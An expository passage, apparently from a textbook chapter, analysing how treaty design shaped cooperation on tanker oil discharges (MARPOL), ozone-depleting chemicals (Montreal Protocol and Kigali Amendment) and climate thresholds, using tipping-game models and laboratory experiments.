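
Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its oil filled some of its empty tanks with seawater, as ballast to keep the ship steady, and washed out the others. The water mixed with the oil clinging to the tank walls, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port. Ronald Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995) puts this residue at about 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons a voyage for an average tanker. Tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way, twice as much as accidents spilled. Scientists disagreed about the lasting harm to marine life. But crude oil can float a long way, and dead seabirds and fouled beaches led the public to press for regulation, above all in Britain and the United States.

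Dumping oily residue at sea was the cheapest way for a tanker captain to get rid of it, and the harm fell on other people. Countries with large fleets had little interest in stopping the practice, and countries that wanted clean coasts could do little to control foreign ships.

Governments signed a treaty on oil discharges in 1954 and amended it in the 1960s. Its successor, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), dates from 1973 and sets three discharge limits. Within 50 miles of a coast and in specially protected areas, a discharge must leave no visible trace of oil on the water. Farther out, a tanker may release at most 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole voyage in ballast, it may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, the last limit cuts the discharge from 400 tons to less than 7, a reduction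 of more than 98 percent. The limits as written were very deep, because Mitchell thought that full compliance would have nearly ended pollution from tankers.

These limits were hard to enforce. Aircraft and naval patrols policed the first two, so a patrol had to be nearby to catch a ship discharging. A coastal state could prosecute a captain who left a visible slick near its shore. Violations of the 60-litre limit, however, went to the courts of the flag state, the country where the ship was registered, which then had to punish one of its own shipowners for polluting someone else's water. The third limit was easier to check, because a tanker that came back for more oil with clean tanks had almost certainly washed them out at sea. But inspectors in the oil-exporting countries had to do the checking, and much of the oil washed up elsewhere.

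*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) cites research by Mitchell which found that tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit from 1954 to 1978. They did so even though, by Mitchell's estimate, careful handling of the residue could save about $17,000 worth of oil a voyage. The oil often belonged to somebody else, so an independent shipowner had to do the extra work while much of the benefit went to the customer. Oil companies, as cargo owners, strongly supported the 1/15,000 limit because it would make independent shipowners save oil that they would otherwise throw away.

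### Regulating the ship

MARPOL, which a second conference revised in 1978, also required ships to have certain equipment. One technology is segregated ballast tanks, which the National Academies define as tanks permanently set aside for ballast water and completely separate from the cargo and fuel systems. In normal weather the ballast never touches oil, so there is no oily ballast to pump out. The other is crude oil washing, in which the crew cleans the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. The crude dissolves much of the residue, which the ship then delivers with the cargo.

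Large tankers built before 1980 had to have either separate ballast tanks or crude oil washing equipment. Those built from 1980 to 1982 had to have separate ballast tanks, and later ones had to have both.

Anyone who examined a ship during construction or inspected it in port could see whether it had the equipment. Port states could prosecute the owner, or detain the ship until it no longer threatened the sea. They could also turn away a tanker without a certificate showing that it met the rules. Downs and colleagues quote Mitchell's estimate that each day of detention cost an operator about $20,000 in lost business, far more than the typical fine. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker, equal to the loss from 250 days of detention, so one short delay would not have persuaded an owner to pay for them. But an owner could hardly rebuild a tanker in port, and after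 one port released the ship, the next could detain it or turn it away.

Mitchell found that compliance with the equipment rules was "almost perfect". As Mitchell points out in *Regime Design Matters*, the equipment rules and the discharge limits applied to the same countries over the same years, and owners had strong financial reasons to break either. A general change in environmental attitudes or in the power of particular states therefore cannot explain why owners complied so much better with the equipment rules. Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules. The equipment rules made violations visible and sanctions credible. They cost governments little to run because they relied on existing institutions, and they prevented most violations, whereas the discharge rules could only try to deter them.

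Compliance here means that the ship carried the equipment. Separate ballast tanks lead almost automatically to cleaner water, since a crew would have to make a deliberate effort to put ballast in a cargo tank, but the effect of crude oil washing still depends on what the crew does.

Downs and colleagues used the case to argue against a "managerial" school of scholars, in which they included Mitchell. This school held that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement contributes little to their compliance. Downs and colleagues replied that the tanker rules worked because ports could detain ships. Mitchell's own list of causes includes potent sanctions, so the two sides are closer on this case than the dispute suggests. It is harder to explain why port states used their power when governments had done so little about the discharge limits.

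### What one closed port does to the others

A coastal state that patrols its waters against discharges protects only those waters, since a captain can wait and pump out the tanks off a country that patrols less. A port state can instead require separate ballast tanks, which make a ship cleaner wherever it sails. It can enforce this requirement without other countries' help by refusing entry to ships that lack the tanks.

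Suppose that tankers trade among twenty ports of equal size. Separate tanks cost an owner $1 million a year, and each port that refuses ships without them costs the owner of such a ship $100,000 a year in lost business. If four ports refuse these ships, the owner loses $400,000 a year, which is less than the tanks would cost. If twelve refuse, the owner loses $1.2 million a year, so installing the tanks is cheaper. Each additional port that refuses these ships makes the tanks worth $100,000 a year more to every owner, wherever that owner is based.

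Port states' incentives also change as more tankers install the equipment. When few tankers have it, a state that requires it will have trouble getting its oil carried and may pay more for freight. Once most tankers have it, a state can require it at almost no cost, and a state that doesn't may attract the tankers without it that others have turned away. States that would not have moved first then have good reason to follow, even without appeals to the common good, because refusing those tankers has become the best policy for each of them.

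This also helps answer Downs and colleagues. Shipowners faced enforcement, and Mitchell (1994), in *Heterogeneities at Two Levels*, calls their compliance coerced. Port states faced something much closer to a coordination problem. The equipment standard is nearly self-enforcing in Stein's strict sense for port states, but not for shipowners, who lose by departing from it only because ports turn them away.

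MARPOL also had a rule that reduced the risk of ratifying early. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Enforcement 1973 Marine Pollution Convention* (1976) explains that the convention would enter into force only when fifteen countries with half of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it. A government that ratified early would therefore not bind its shipowners under the treaty until a large part of their competition was bound too. Ratification was still under way three years after the signing, but the United States was already applying some of the convention's provisions to tankers entering its ports, including foreign ones.

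### Who paid and who objected

Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules. They argued that the discharge limits could protect the sea just as well for less money, and in theory they were right. Separate ballast tanks cost $5 million to build and added $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful procedures could save $17,000 a voyage, a difference of $18,500. The tanks also took up space that could have carried cargo. Oil companies preferred the discharge limits too. The owner of a new tanker got nothing back for the extra expense, while the benefit went to people who lived near or visited the coast.

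Mitchell reports that opponents of separate ballast tanks accepted the rules largely to avert an American proposal to require double hulls, which were even more expensive. In Nash's bargaining model, the United States had worsened its opponents' disagreement point, because they could no longer count on keeping the old ships and the old rules if they rejected separate ballast tanks. The American position was believable because so many tankers needed access to American ports.

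The 1978 conference set stricter rules for newer tankers than for existing ones. In *Crude Oil Washing*, Barker and Allsop of BP Shipping describe how existing tankers were allowed to use that method instead of separate ballast tanks, which preserved their carrying capacity. The delegates thus shifted much of the cost to ships not yet built, a common way to win the consent of existing owners.

Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, traces the change to a new leader. Britain, which had led the early efforts, was moderately committed and, on its own, moderately powerful. The United States cared much more about the pollution, had far more influence over other countries, and had more than fifteen years of failed policy to draw on. Governments had learned from those failures by the 1970s, but the country that most wanted to act on the lesson was now also the one most able to press others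 to do so.

A similar sequence followed in the 1990s. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers trading with the United States to have double hulls, and required owners to phase out their single-hulled ships. Shipbuilders started on the new designs, although some in the industry had predicted the end of the American oil trade, according to Maritime Reporter (2010). The US Coast Guard worked out standards with the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping body, which eventually amended MARPOL to match.

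American pressure makes the treaty's depth hard to estimate, because depth depends on what would have happened without the treaty. Tankers that served the United States might have had to install the equipment anyway under American law. The treaty's own contribution was to extend the requirement to the rest of the world's fleet and give shipowners one standard instead of several.

### The tipping game

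*Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) describes the tanker rules as a tipping game, in which each player wants to contribute if and only if the number of contributors is above a certain threshold.

The model starts from a prisoners' dilemma with N identical players. Each contribution gives every player, including the contributor, a benefit of b and costs the contributor c. If k others contribute, a contributor gets b(k + 1) − c and an abstainer gets bk. Since c is greater than b, a player always gets c − b more by abstaining.

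In the tipping game, if m others contribute, the payoffs are

contributing: b(m + 1) − c − d

abstaining: αm

Here d is the extra cost of the less efficient instrument, such as a ballast tank that does the work of a careful crew. The other new term, α, is what an abstainer still receives from each contribution, and it is smaller than b. In the dilemma an abstainer receives the full b. The two payoffs are equal when m(b − α) = c + d − b, so the tipping point is

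τ = (c + d − b)/(b − α)

A player does better by contributing if more than τ others contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg set b = 2, c = 5 and α = 0, with five players. If d = 0, then τ = 3/2 = 1.5, so at least two others must contribute. If d = 2, then τ = 5/2 = 2.5, so at least three others must. The table shows a player's payoff in each game, including 5 tokens that the experimenters gave everyone so that nobody could lose money.

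| Number of others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma: contribute** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **Dilemma: abstain** | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| **Tipping, d = 0: contribute** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **Tipping, d = 2: contribute** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **Either tipping game: abstain** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the dilemma, each player gets 10 if everyone contributes, but a player could get 13 by abstaining while the others contribute. In the tipping games, a player who does this gets 5, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. Full cooperation gives each player 10 if d = 0 and 8 if d = 2. Everyone abstaining is an equilibrium in all three games and gives each player 5.

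The version with d = 2 is a stag hunt. If a player thinks each of the others is equally likely to contribute or abstain, it should expect two of them to contribute. It would then get 4 on average by contributing and 5 by abstaining, so abstaining is safer. With d = 0, it would get 6 on average by contributing, so contributing is both the safer choice and the best one for the group.

The tipping point depends heavily on α. Suppose an abstainer still gets 1 from each contribution, half of what a contributor gets. The tipping point rises to 3 if d = 0, which five players can still reach. If d = 2, it rises to 5, but each player has only four others, so contributing is never worthwhile. An expensive standard therefore creates a tipping game only if it excludes abstainers from most of the benefits. No country can be excluded from the benefits of a cleaner ocean, but ports can exclude ships from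 trade, and this gave owners who met the standard an advantage over those who did not.

### Letting groups choose their game

Governments can choose between discharge limits and equipment rules, so Barrett and Dannenberg let the players in their experiment choose the game. They recruited 300 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in fixed groups of five. In the two main treatments, with 20 groups each, a group voted four times, by simple majority, on whether to play the dilemma or the tipping game, and played the chosen game for five rounds after each vote. Everyone could see how each member had voted and, after each round, what each had contributed. Each token was worth ten euro cents.

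In one treatment the tipping game had d = 0, so it could give the players as much as full cooperation in the dilemma would. Eleven of the 20 groups chose the tipping game at the first vote. The other nine chose the dilemma, where their contributions fell from 31 percent to 9 percent within five rounds, and switched at the second vote. From then on every group played the tipping game, with contributions at or very near 100 percent.

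With d = 2, the tipping game offered at most 8 instead of 10, and the groups behaved very differently.

| Vote | Groups in the dilemma | Contributions | Average payoff | Groups in the tipping game | Contributions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 39% | 7.0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 18 | 24% | 6.2 | 2 | 90% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 26% | 6.3 | 4 | 90% | 7.1 |
| 4 | 11 | 10% | 5.5 | 9 | 94% | 7.5 |

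All 20 groups started with the dilemma, and ten never left it. By the last five rounds, the groups in the dilemma were earning only 0.5 more than they would have with no cooperation, while those in the tipping game were earning 2.5 more.

Their first choice, the dilemma, was reasonable, because players earned 7.0 on average in the first five rounds, almost as much as they later earned in the tipping game. It became the worse choice because cooperation declined, and the groups that had cooperated best at the start were the slowest to leave. When asked afterwards for advice, many players in the groups that never switched still recommended the dilemma. One typical player wished the next players "a more cooperative group than the one I had". These players blamed the people in their group, although the game's incentives would have eroded cooperation in most groups.

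Barrett and Dannenberg concede that they cannot rule out that the groups that switched were better at cooperating and would have done well in any game, but they have some evidence against it. Some players voted for the dilemma twice, winning the first vote and losing the second. Three quarters of them earned more in the tipping game than they had in the dilemma.

In a further treatment, also with 20 groups and d = 2, everyone played five rounds of each game before voting. Five groups failed to reach the good equilibrium in the tipping game, which never happened in the groups that voted first. All five then chose the dilemma and never played the tipping game again, although they contributed very little in the dilemma too. The other 15 groups had learned that the tipping game worked, and all chose it at least once in the two votes.

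Barrett and Dannenberg think that the five groups failed because they could not signal their intentions by voting. A player who doesn't intend to contribute has little reason to vote for the tipping game, so a public vote for it works as a kind of promise. If three of the five players vote for it, each of them sees only two other supporters, but contributing is worthwhile only if at least three others contribute. The two who lost the vote see three supporters, so contributing is worthwhile for them. If the supporters understand this, they can expect everyone to contribute. The groups may also have failed because they had not chosen the game themselves, since earlier experiments had found that people cooperate more under rules they have voted for.

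Choosing between a dilemma and a tipping game therefore partly means choosing between two risks. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) found theoretically that linking a public good to trade cooperation has the same weakness. It creates at best a coordination game, and players cannot rely on reaching the better equilibrium.

### From students to shipping states

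Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel between the student groups that had to settle for second best and the history of tanker regulation. Negotiators tried for more than fifty years to limit discharges directly, and turned to an equipment standard only after those efforts had disappointed them. The two cases are similar, but the students had an easier task in several ways.

The players in the laboratory experiment all faced the same extra cost d and received the same benefit, so they had no shares to dispute. In the tanker negotiations, shipowners and their flag states paid for separate ballast tanks that mainly protected other countries' coasts, and oil companies had different interests from independent owners. The experiment's majority vote also bound the whole group, whereas a government that loses a vote at a conference can refuse to ratify the treaty. In the 1970s, American pressure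 largely took the place of that binding vote.

These differences between states were obstacles, but Mitchell argues in *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* that the rules succeeded because they made use of them. A country that cared strongly about oil pollution and also controlled valuable ports could act before the others were ready. In the model, five identical players face the same tipping point, and none will move alone. The United States, by contrast, was willing to bear the cost of moving early, and the size of its market brought other countries closer to the point where moving would benefit them too. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether negotiators will recognize a useful standard than on how unequal states come to agree on one.

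The shipping states' complaint about cost also deserves weight. In the experiment, full cooperation in the dilemma would have earned each player 5 more than no cooperation, while the tipping game could earn each player at most 3 more. Giving up two fifths of the possible benefit was sensible because the groups in the dilemma ended up with only 0.5. If d had been 4, the tipping game could have earned each player only 1 more, and a player would have needed all four others to contribute. An equipment standard is worth its extra cost only if the cheaper rule would have failed. For tankers, more than two decades of discharges far above the legal limit are good evidence that discharge limits would have failed, at least with the surveillance of the time.

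An equipment standard also solves only the part of the problem that the equipment physically removes. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, observes that joining a treaty can be a coordination game while the problem it addresses is still a prisoners' dilemma. Ships with separate ballast tanks still produce other oily waste, and a crew can still save money by dumping it. According to *The problem of small scale marine oil spills discharged by unattributable vessels*, large spills have become much rarer, but most small ones are deliberate discharges of oily sludge and bilge water, the dirty water that collects at the bottom of a ship. Enforcement problems have also persisted. *Marine Pollution*, a 2000 report on cruise ships by the US Congress's audit office, found that the authorities had greatly reduced aerial surveillance and that the process for following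 up cases referred to flag states had broken down.

Port inspections do not guarantee quick agreement either. Ballast water can carry living organisms from one sea to another, and governments negotiated a separate convention to control this. Wan (2016), in *Four routes to better maritime governance*, counts 27 years of effort before Finland's accession in September 2016 met the conditions for its entry into force.

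Tipping can also stop short of the whole fleet if enough ports stay open to substandard ships. The Ocean Foundation's *The Skipper Seizure* reports that Russia's shadow fleet, mostly ageing tankers that carry oil despite sanctions, has tripled since 2022, and predicts that more of its operators will cut corners. Many of these ships presumably have the ballast tanks that MARPOL requires, because their first owners built them for the ordinary market. But an owner who can earn enough from ports with few checks loses nothing when stricter ports refuse the ship.

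## The ozone treaty: trade restrictions and payments

Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of the ozone layer, whereas ports can turn away a substandard tanker. This layer of gas, 10 to 50 kilometres above the ground, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Industry used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. These chemicals break down the ozone layer, and they do the same damage wherever they escape. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs and similar chemicals. The parties restricted trade with countries that did not join, and from 1990 they paid developing countries to take part.

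### The first limits

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1978 the United States banned them in most spray cans. When treaty talks began in 1981, the United States proposed controls on particular uses, starting with spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The dispute resembled a battle of the sexes game. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes slow progress in the talks. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

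Two months later, the British Antarctic Survey presented evidence of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By September 1987, the negotiators had agreed to limit both production and consumption, because they feared that limiting only one would favour industry in some regions over others. The parties would halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. From 1993, they would also freeze their production and consumption of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

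By 1992 the parties had gone much further, agreeing that developed countries would stop using CFCs almost entirely by the end of 1995. Dutch and American researchers estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 without any limits and double under the 1987 limits. Under the 1992 limits, they estimated that rates would rise by about 10 percent at most, peaking around 2060.

The protocol's rules made it easier to tighten controls. Once a meeting of the parties agrees to a faster schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, the new schedule binds every party six months later without ratification. A majority can in theory decide this, although in practice the parties have relied on consensus. Adding a new chemical requires ratification and binds only the parties that ratify.

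Some political scientists interpret this history as an early stage of coordination, among countries that gained far more from the limits than the limits cost them, followed by a stage of deeper cooperation. This account fits the United States and Europe reasonably well, but it does not explain why countries with less to gain also joined.

### Why staying out became more expensive

Parties had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. They also listed products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, that they would no longer import from non-parties. The protocol raised the possibility of a further ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, which could have covered anything from electronics to frozen food. Non-parties were exempt if they met the protocol's limits and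 submitted data to prove it, so a country could avoid the restrictions without joining.

A small model shows how these bans could change a government's decision. Suppose that phasing out CFCs costs a country c and is worth b to every country, including itself. A country outside the treaty loses t for each party that it cannot trade with. If k other countries are parties, the payoffs are

joining: b(k + 1) − c

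staying out: bk − tk

The outsider enjoys the full benefit, bk, of what the others do, so this term cancels out of the comparison. Joining pays if

kt > c − b

If c = 5 and b = 2, a country that phases out CFCs by itself loses 3. If t is 0.2, a country gains by joining once there are more than 15 other parties. With 10 parties, an outsider loses 2 in trade but saves 3 by staying out. With 20 parties, it loses 4 in trade, so it does better to join. Without the trade restrictions, t would be zero and no number of parties would make joining worthwhile. The OECD calls the restrictions' effect an "accelerator factor", because each new party shrinks the market left to those outside.

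The restrictions thus turn a prisoners' dilemma into the kind of tipping game that port rules created for tankers. In a world of 40 such countries, full membership and no membership are both equilibria. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, showed that a credible threat to restrict trade can sustain full cooperation if the treaty, like MARPOL, takes effect only after enough countries have joined. In equilibrium, no country actually restricts trade.

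Real countries would have different tipping points. An exporter that loses 0.5 for each closed market should join once there are more than 6 other parties. A country with a large home market and its own CFC factories might lose only 0.05, and it would hold out until there were more than 60.

The trade restrictions could work only if outsiders believed that the parties would impose them. Restricting trade normally hurts both the country that does it and its target, so a government may threaten it and then back down. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that the ozone threat was credible because the restrictions prevented leakage, the movement of polluting production to countries without limits. Suppose a party loses 0.1 in business if it refuses to trade with an outsider, but loses 0.3 if it keeps trading, because factories that use CFCs move to the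 outsider and sell their goods back. The party is then better off carrying out the threat, even if the outsider never joins the treaty.

An accounting rule gave exporting countries a further reason to want their customers to join. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFCs and exported 20 had to count all 100 against its consumption limit if the buyer was a non-party, but only 80 if the buyer was a party.

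South Korea is the best example of how the trade restrictions worked. Its factories supplied 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and the OECD thought it could probably have become self-sufficient. By early estimates, switching away from these chemicals would cost far more than any help it could expect. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mostly to markets that the protocol might close, and it joined the protocol in 1992.

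CFCs were used as solvents in electronics production and left no detectable trace in the finished goods, so only the proposed ban on products made with CFCs could have affected much of this trade. In 1993 the parties accepted expert advice that such a ban would cost far more than it was worth, and they never adopted one. South Korea had joined before that decision, so the threat of a ban may have helped to bring in one of the most important holdouts, even though the parties could not easily have carried it out.

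Barrett writes that the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions. The import ban formally applied from 1990, when many countries were still outside the treaty, so the claim is better read as meaning that the bans had no countries left to apply to once membership had spread. The parties were more willing to threaten outsiders than one another. In 1997 they agreed to license all trade in the controlled chemicals because smuggling had become a serious problem, but they rejected a proposal to stop trading with parties that failed to set up a licensing system.

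### Paying developing countries to join

Hardly any developing countries apart from Mexico joined the protocol before 1990, despite the trade restrictions and the ten extra years they were allowed to meet the limits. This grace period was open only to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year, so it did little harm to the ozone layer in the short run.

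India and China had nearly 40 percent of the world's population, and many millions of their people would soon be able to afford refrigerators and air conditioners. If the two countries met that demand with CFCs, the cuts in rich countries would achieve little in the long run. India was already planning to expand production. Both governments made clear they would join only if they received enough money. Trade restrictions alone put less pressure on them than on South Korea because they could supply large markets at home.

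After hard negotiations in London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund. Developed countries pay into it according to the United Nations scale of contributions. The Fund covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of replacing the old chemicals. The parties set its first budget at $160 million for 1991–1993, plus $80 million for the accession of India and China. They added $510 million for 1994–1996 and $540 million for 1997–1999. By July 2007, according to Barrett, contributions had reached $2.27 billion.

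The parties had to bargain over the size of these side payments. Suppose a phase-out costs a developing country 5 and is worth 2 to that country and 10 to the rich countries together. The developing country will accept any payment above 3, and the rich countries will pay anything below 10. Nash's solution divides the gain equally, with a payment of 6.5. Now suppose staying outside would cost the developing country 3.2 in lost trade. This worsens its disagreement point, so the payment that divides the gain equally falls to 4.9.

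The trade restrictions could thus reduce what donors had to pay for agreement, while payments could help the restrictions become effective sooner. In the membership model, a payment of 2 to each country that joins lowers the tipping point from 15 other parties to 5. The rule of paying incremental costs also gave negotiators a focal point, so they did not have to settle a separate payment for every country's consent. They could still argue over which costs were incremental and how much money the Fund should have.

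Control of the money was another possible source of conflict. The Fund's executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. It aims for consensus, but if it has to vote, a decision needs two thirds of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other.

Membership grew quickly after 1990. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India joined in 1992 both because it was promised payments and because the market open to non-parties was shrinking. According to the OECD, the Fund was critical for bringing in India and China, whose accession then made joining worthwhile for practically every other country. By September 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol.

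The bargain had drawbacks. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main CFCs and halons fell by 88 percent in the European Community, but it nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India, as the grace period allowed. The Fund was slow to pay out money in its early years. The two schedules also split the world market between old and new equipment. In 1997 African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators and other products would keep their countries dependent on CFCs, and the other parties responded with recommendations instead of a binding rule.

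### Was ozone simply an easy problem?

In a rival explanation, the treaty's design mattered much less. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, points out that reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available and that most countries expected the benefits of acting to exceed the costs. For some influential states, the benefits were large enough to justify acting alone. In the membership model, b is greater than c for these states. A country with a b of 6 and a c of 5 would phase out CFCs without any treaty, so its membership would have no depth.

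Barrett accepts much of this. Ozone depletion harmed every country, the expected deaths from skin cancer made the harm severe, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements. DuPont, the largest American producer, no longer earned much from CFCs because its patents had expired, and it stood to profit from a market for replacements. The 1978 American ban on CFCs in spray cans is further evidence that some governments would act alone, although spray cans were among the easier uses to give up.

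Substitutes for CFCs looked much less promising before the treaty than after it. In 1987, American equipment worth more than $128 billion relied on CFCs, and industry argued that it had no acceptable and affordable alternatives. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the problem at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that companies opposed the protocol right up to the signing. At an event on alternatives that Andersen organised in Montreal before the signing, company representatives offered almost nothing. After governments signed, the same companies looked again and found they could do far more than they had expected.

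DuPont's statements fit both explanations. In October 1986, almost a year before the signing, the company announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives. It evidently knew that substitutes were possible, but implied that it would not develop them on that scale unless governments created the demand. The treaty created that demand, and costs then fell faster than DuPont had foreseen. In 1989 it expected technologies without fluorocarbons to replace 32 percent of CFC use by 2000, and four years later it expected 49 percent. Low costs are therefore partly a result of the treaty, so they are a weaker explanation of why governments signed it.

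The two explanations also lead to different predictions about who joined and when. If every country found that its benefits exceeded its costs, one country's decision should not have depended on how many others had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt, because of the trade restrictions. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that liberalized trade ratified the protocol's later amendments faster, as one would expect if governments worried about losing markets.

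Neither finding is decisive. Each new party also enlarged the market for substitutes, which made them cheaper and could have encouraged others to join even without trade restrictions. And governments that open their markets may be more willing to sign international agreements of every kind.

The easy-problem explanation fits South Korea less well, because its CFC industry was growing and it expected high costs. Yet it too had the grace period, the prospect of technical help and a fear of being left with outdated technology. The OECD lists all these motives and concludes that nobody can separate their effects. Although governments knew about the trade restrictions from 1987, most developing countries waited until money was on offer, which counts against giving the restrictions all the credit.

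The explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Suppose that b is 6 for 16 of the 40 countries in the model and 2 for the other 24. The 16 phase out CFCs in any case. Without trade restrictions, the 24 stay out. With restrictions, each loses 3.2 by staying out and only 3 by joining, so they all join. Large benefits at home would account for the first 16 members, and the trade restrictions for the rest. On this reading, the protocol was fairly shallow for the countries that led it and deep for many that followed.

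### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, after seven years of negotiations, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs as well. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) cites a projection that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

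This agreement is a useful comparison because one favourable condition, a country's benefit from its own cuts, was weaker. A country that cuts its use of HFCs helps slow warming everywhere, but it does not protect its own people from skin cancer. But substitutes existed for many uses, and the chemical industry again supported the agreement, even pressing the first Trump administration to join.

Earlier limits had distinguished only between developed and developing countries. In Kigali the negotiators split each of these into two groups.

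| Group | First limit | Next step | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% cut in 2024 | 85% by 2036 |
| Five countries in eastern Europe and central Asia | Limits from 2020 | 35% cut in 2025 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | Cuts start in 2029 | 80% by 2045 |
| Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia | Freeze in 2028 | Cuts start in 2032 | 85% by 2047 |

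The ten hot countries received more time because some substitutes worked less well in high temperatures. They also have a later baseline, which is the level from which the treaty measures cuts. It draws on their consumption in 2024, 2025 and 2026. When a country's HFC use is growing, a later baseline lets it use more after the cuts, and worldwide use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016. If a country used 100 units that year and its use grew by 10 percent a year, it would average about 236 units over the three baseline years. An 85 percent cut from that average would leave it with 35 units, whereas the same cut from its 2016 level would leave 15. A country can also gain by using more while its baseline is being set.

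Allowing different terms for governments that dislike the common ones makes agreement easier, but it also gives every government a reason to argue that its circumstances are special. Gilligan's model suggests that such a treaty can still gain members without becoming shallower for the rest.

The amendment also extends the restrictions on trade with non-parties to cover HFCs, but with a delayed start. Even so, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026. The 22 still outside included Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan.

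A delayed ban can still affect decisions, because a company building an air-conditioner factory has to consider which markets will be open years later. But most governments ratified before the ban had blocked any sales, so other motives must have mattered too. Money was available early. The Multilateral Fund spent $18.7 million in 141 developing countries to support ratification and prepare for the limits, according to the Ozone Secretariat's July 2026 draft briefing. By October the Fund had approved first-stage national plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million.

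The early results are good, though the hardest cuts are still to come. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and in developing countries the decline began before the freeze took effect. All but one of the developed countries have met their first targets, and almost all the developing countries due to freeze their use in 2024 did so. But of 122 countries with adequate data, the campaign group EIA (2025) counted 14 whose latest reported consumption was above their baseline, though some of these figures were for 2023, before the freeze applied.

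These results depend largely on what governments report. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, do not match the levels scientists observe in the atmosphere. When the parties met in Kigali again in November 2026, they asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on measures to strengthen licensing and combat illegal trade.

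The parties also had to decide how much money the Fund should have for 2027–2029. During the talks, allAfrica reported that the protocol's expert panel had estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. After bargaining into early Saturday morning, the parties settled on $695 million, little more than half the panel's lowest estimate. The Ozone Secretariat described the sum as adequate. Only $360 million was new money, and the other $335 million was left over from earlier budgets.

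## Dangerous climate thresholds: when a known limit produces coordination

The parties to the ozone treaty had to create a penalty for countries that stayed out. For some other environmental problems, the penalty may occur naturally. If an ice sheet starts to collapse once carbon dioxide in the air reaches a certain level, countries that together emit slightly too much will suffer a very large loss. Countries that share a fish stock face a similar danger if the stock cannot recover once it falls below a certain size.

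In Barrett's (2013) model, from *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, fear of such a threshold can hold a climate treaty together, provided governments know where the threshold lies and would lose enough by crossing it. Experiments mostly support this, but they also show that unequal players have to bargain over who pays.

### The threshold model

In the model, N identical countries each choose how much to cut emissions. Country i cuts q<sub>i</sub> units at a cost of cq<sub>i</sub>²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. The cuts add up to A, and each unit of A is worth b to every country because it slows gradual warming. If A falls short of a threshold Q, every country also loses X. Country i's payoff is

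bA − cq<sub>i</sub>²/2 if A ≥ Q

bA − cq<sub>i</sub>²/2 − X if A < Q

Barrett's example has 20 countries, b = c = 1, and a threshold that can be avoided only if total cuts reach 600 units. If there were no threshold, a country acting alone would cut 1 unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. If all the countries cooperated fully against gradual warming, each would cut 20 units, or 400 in total. To avoid the threshold, each has to cut 30 units.

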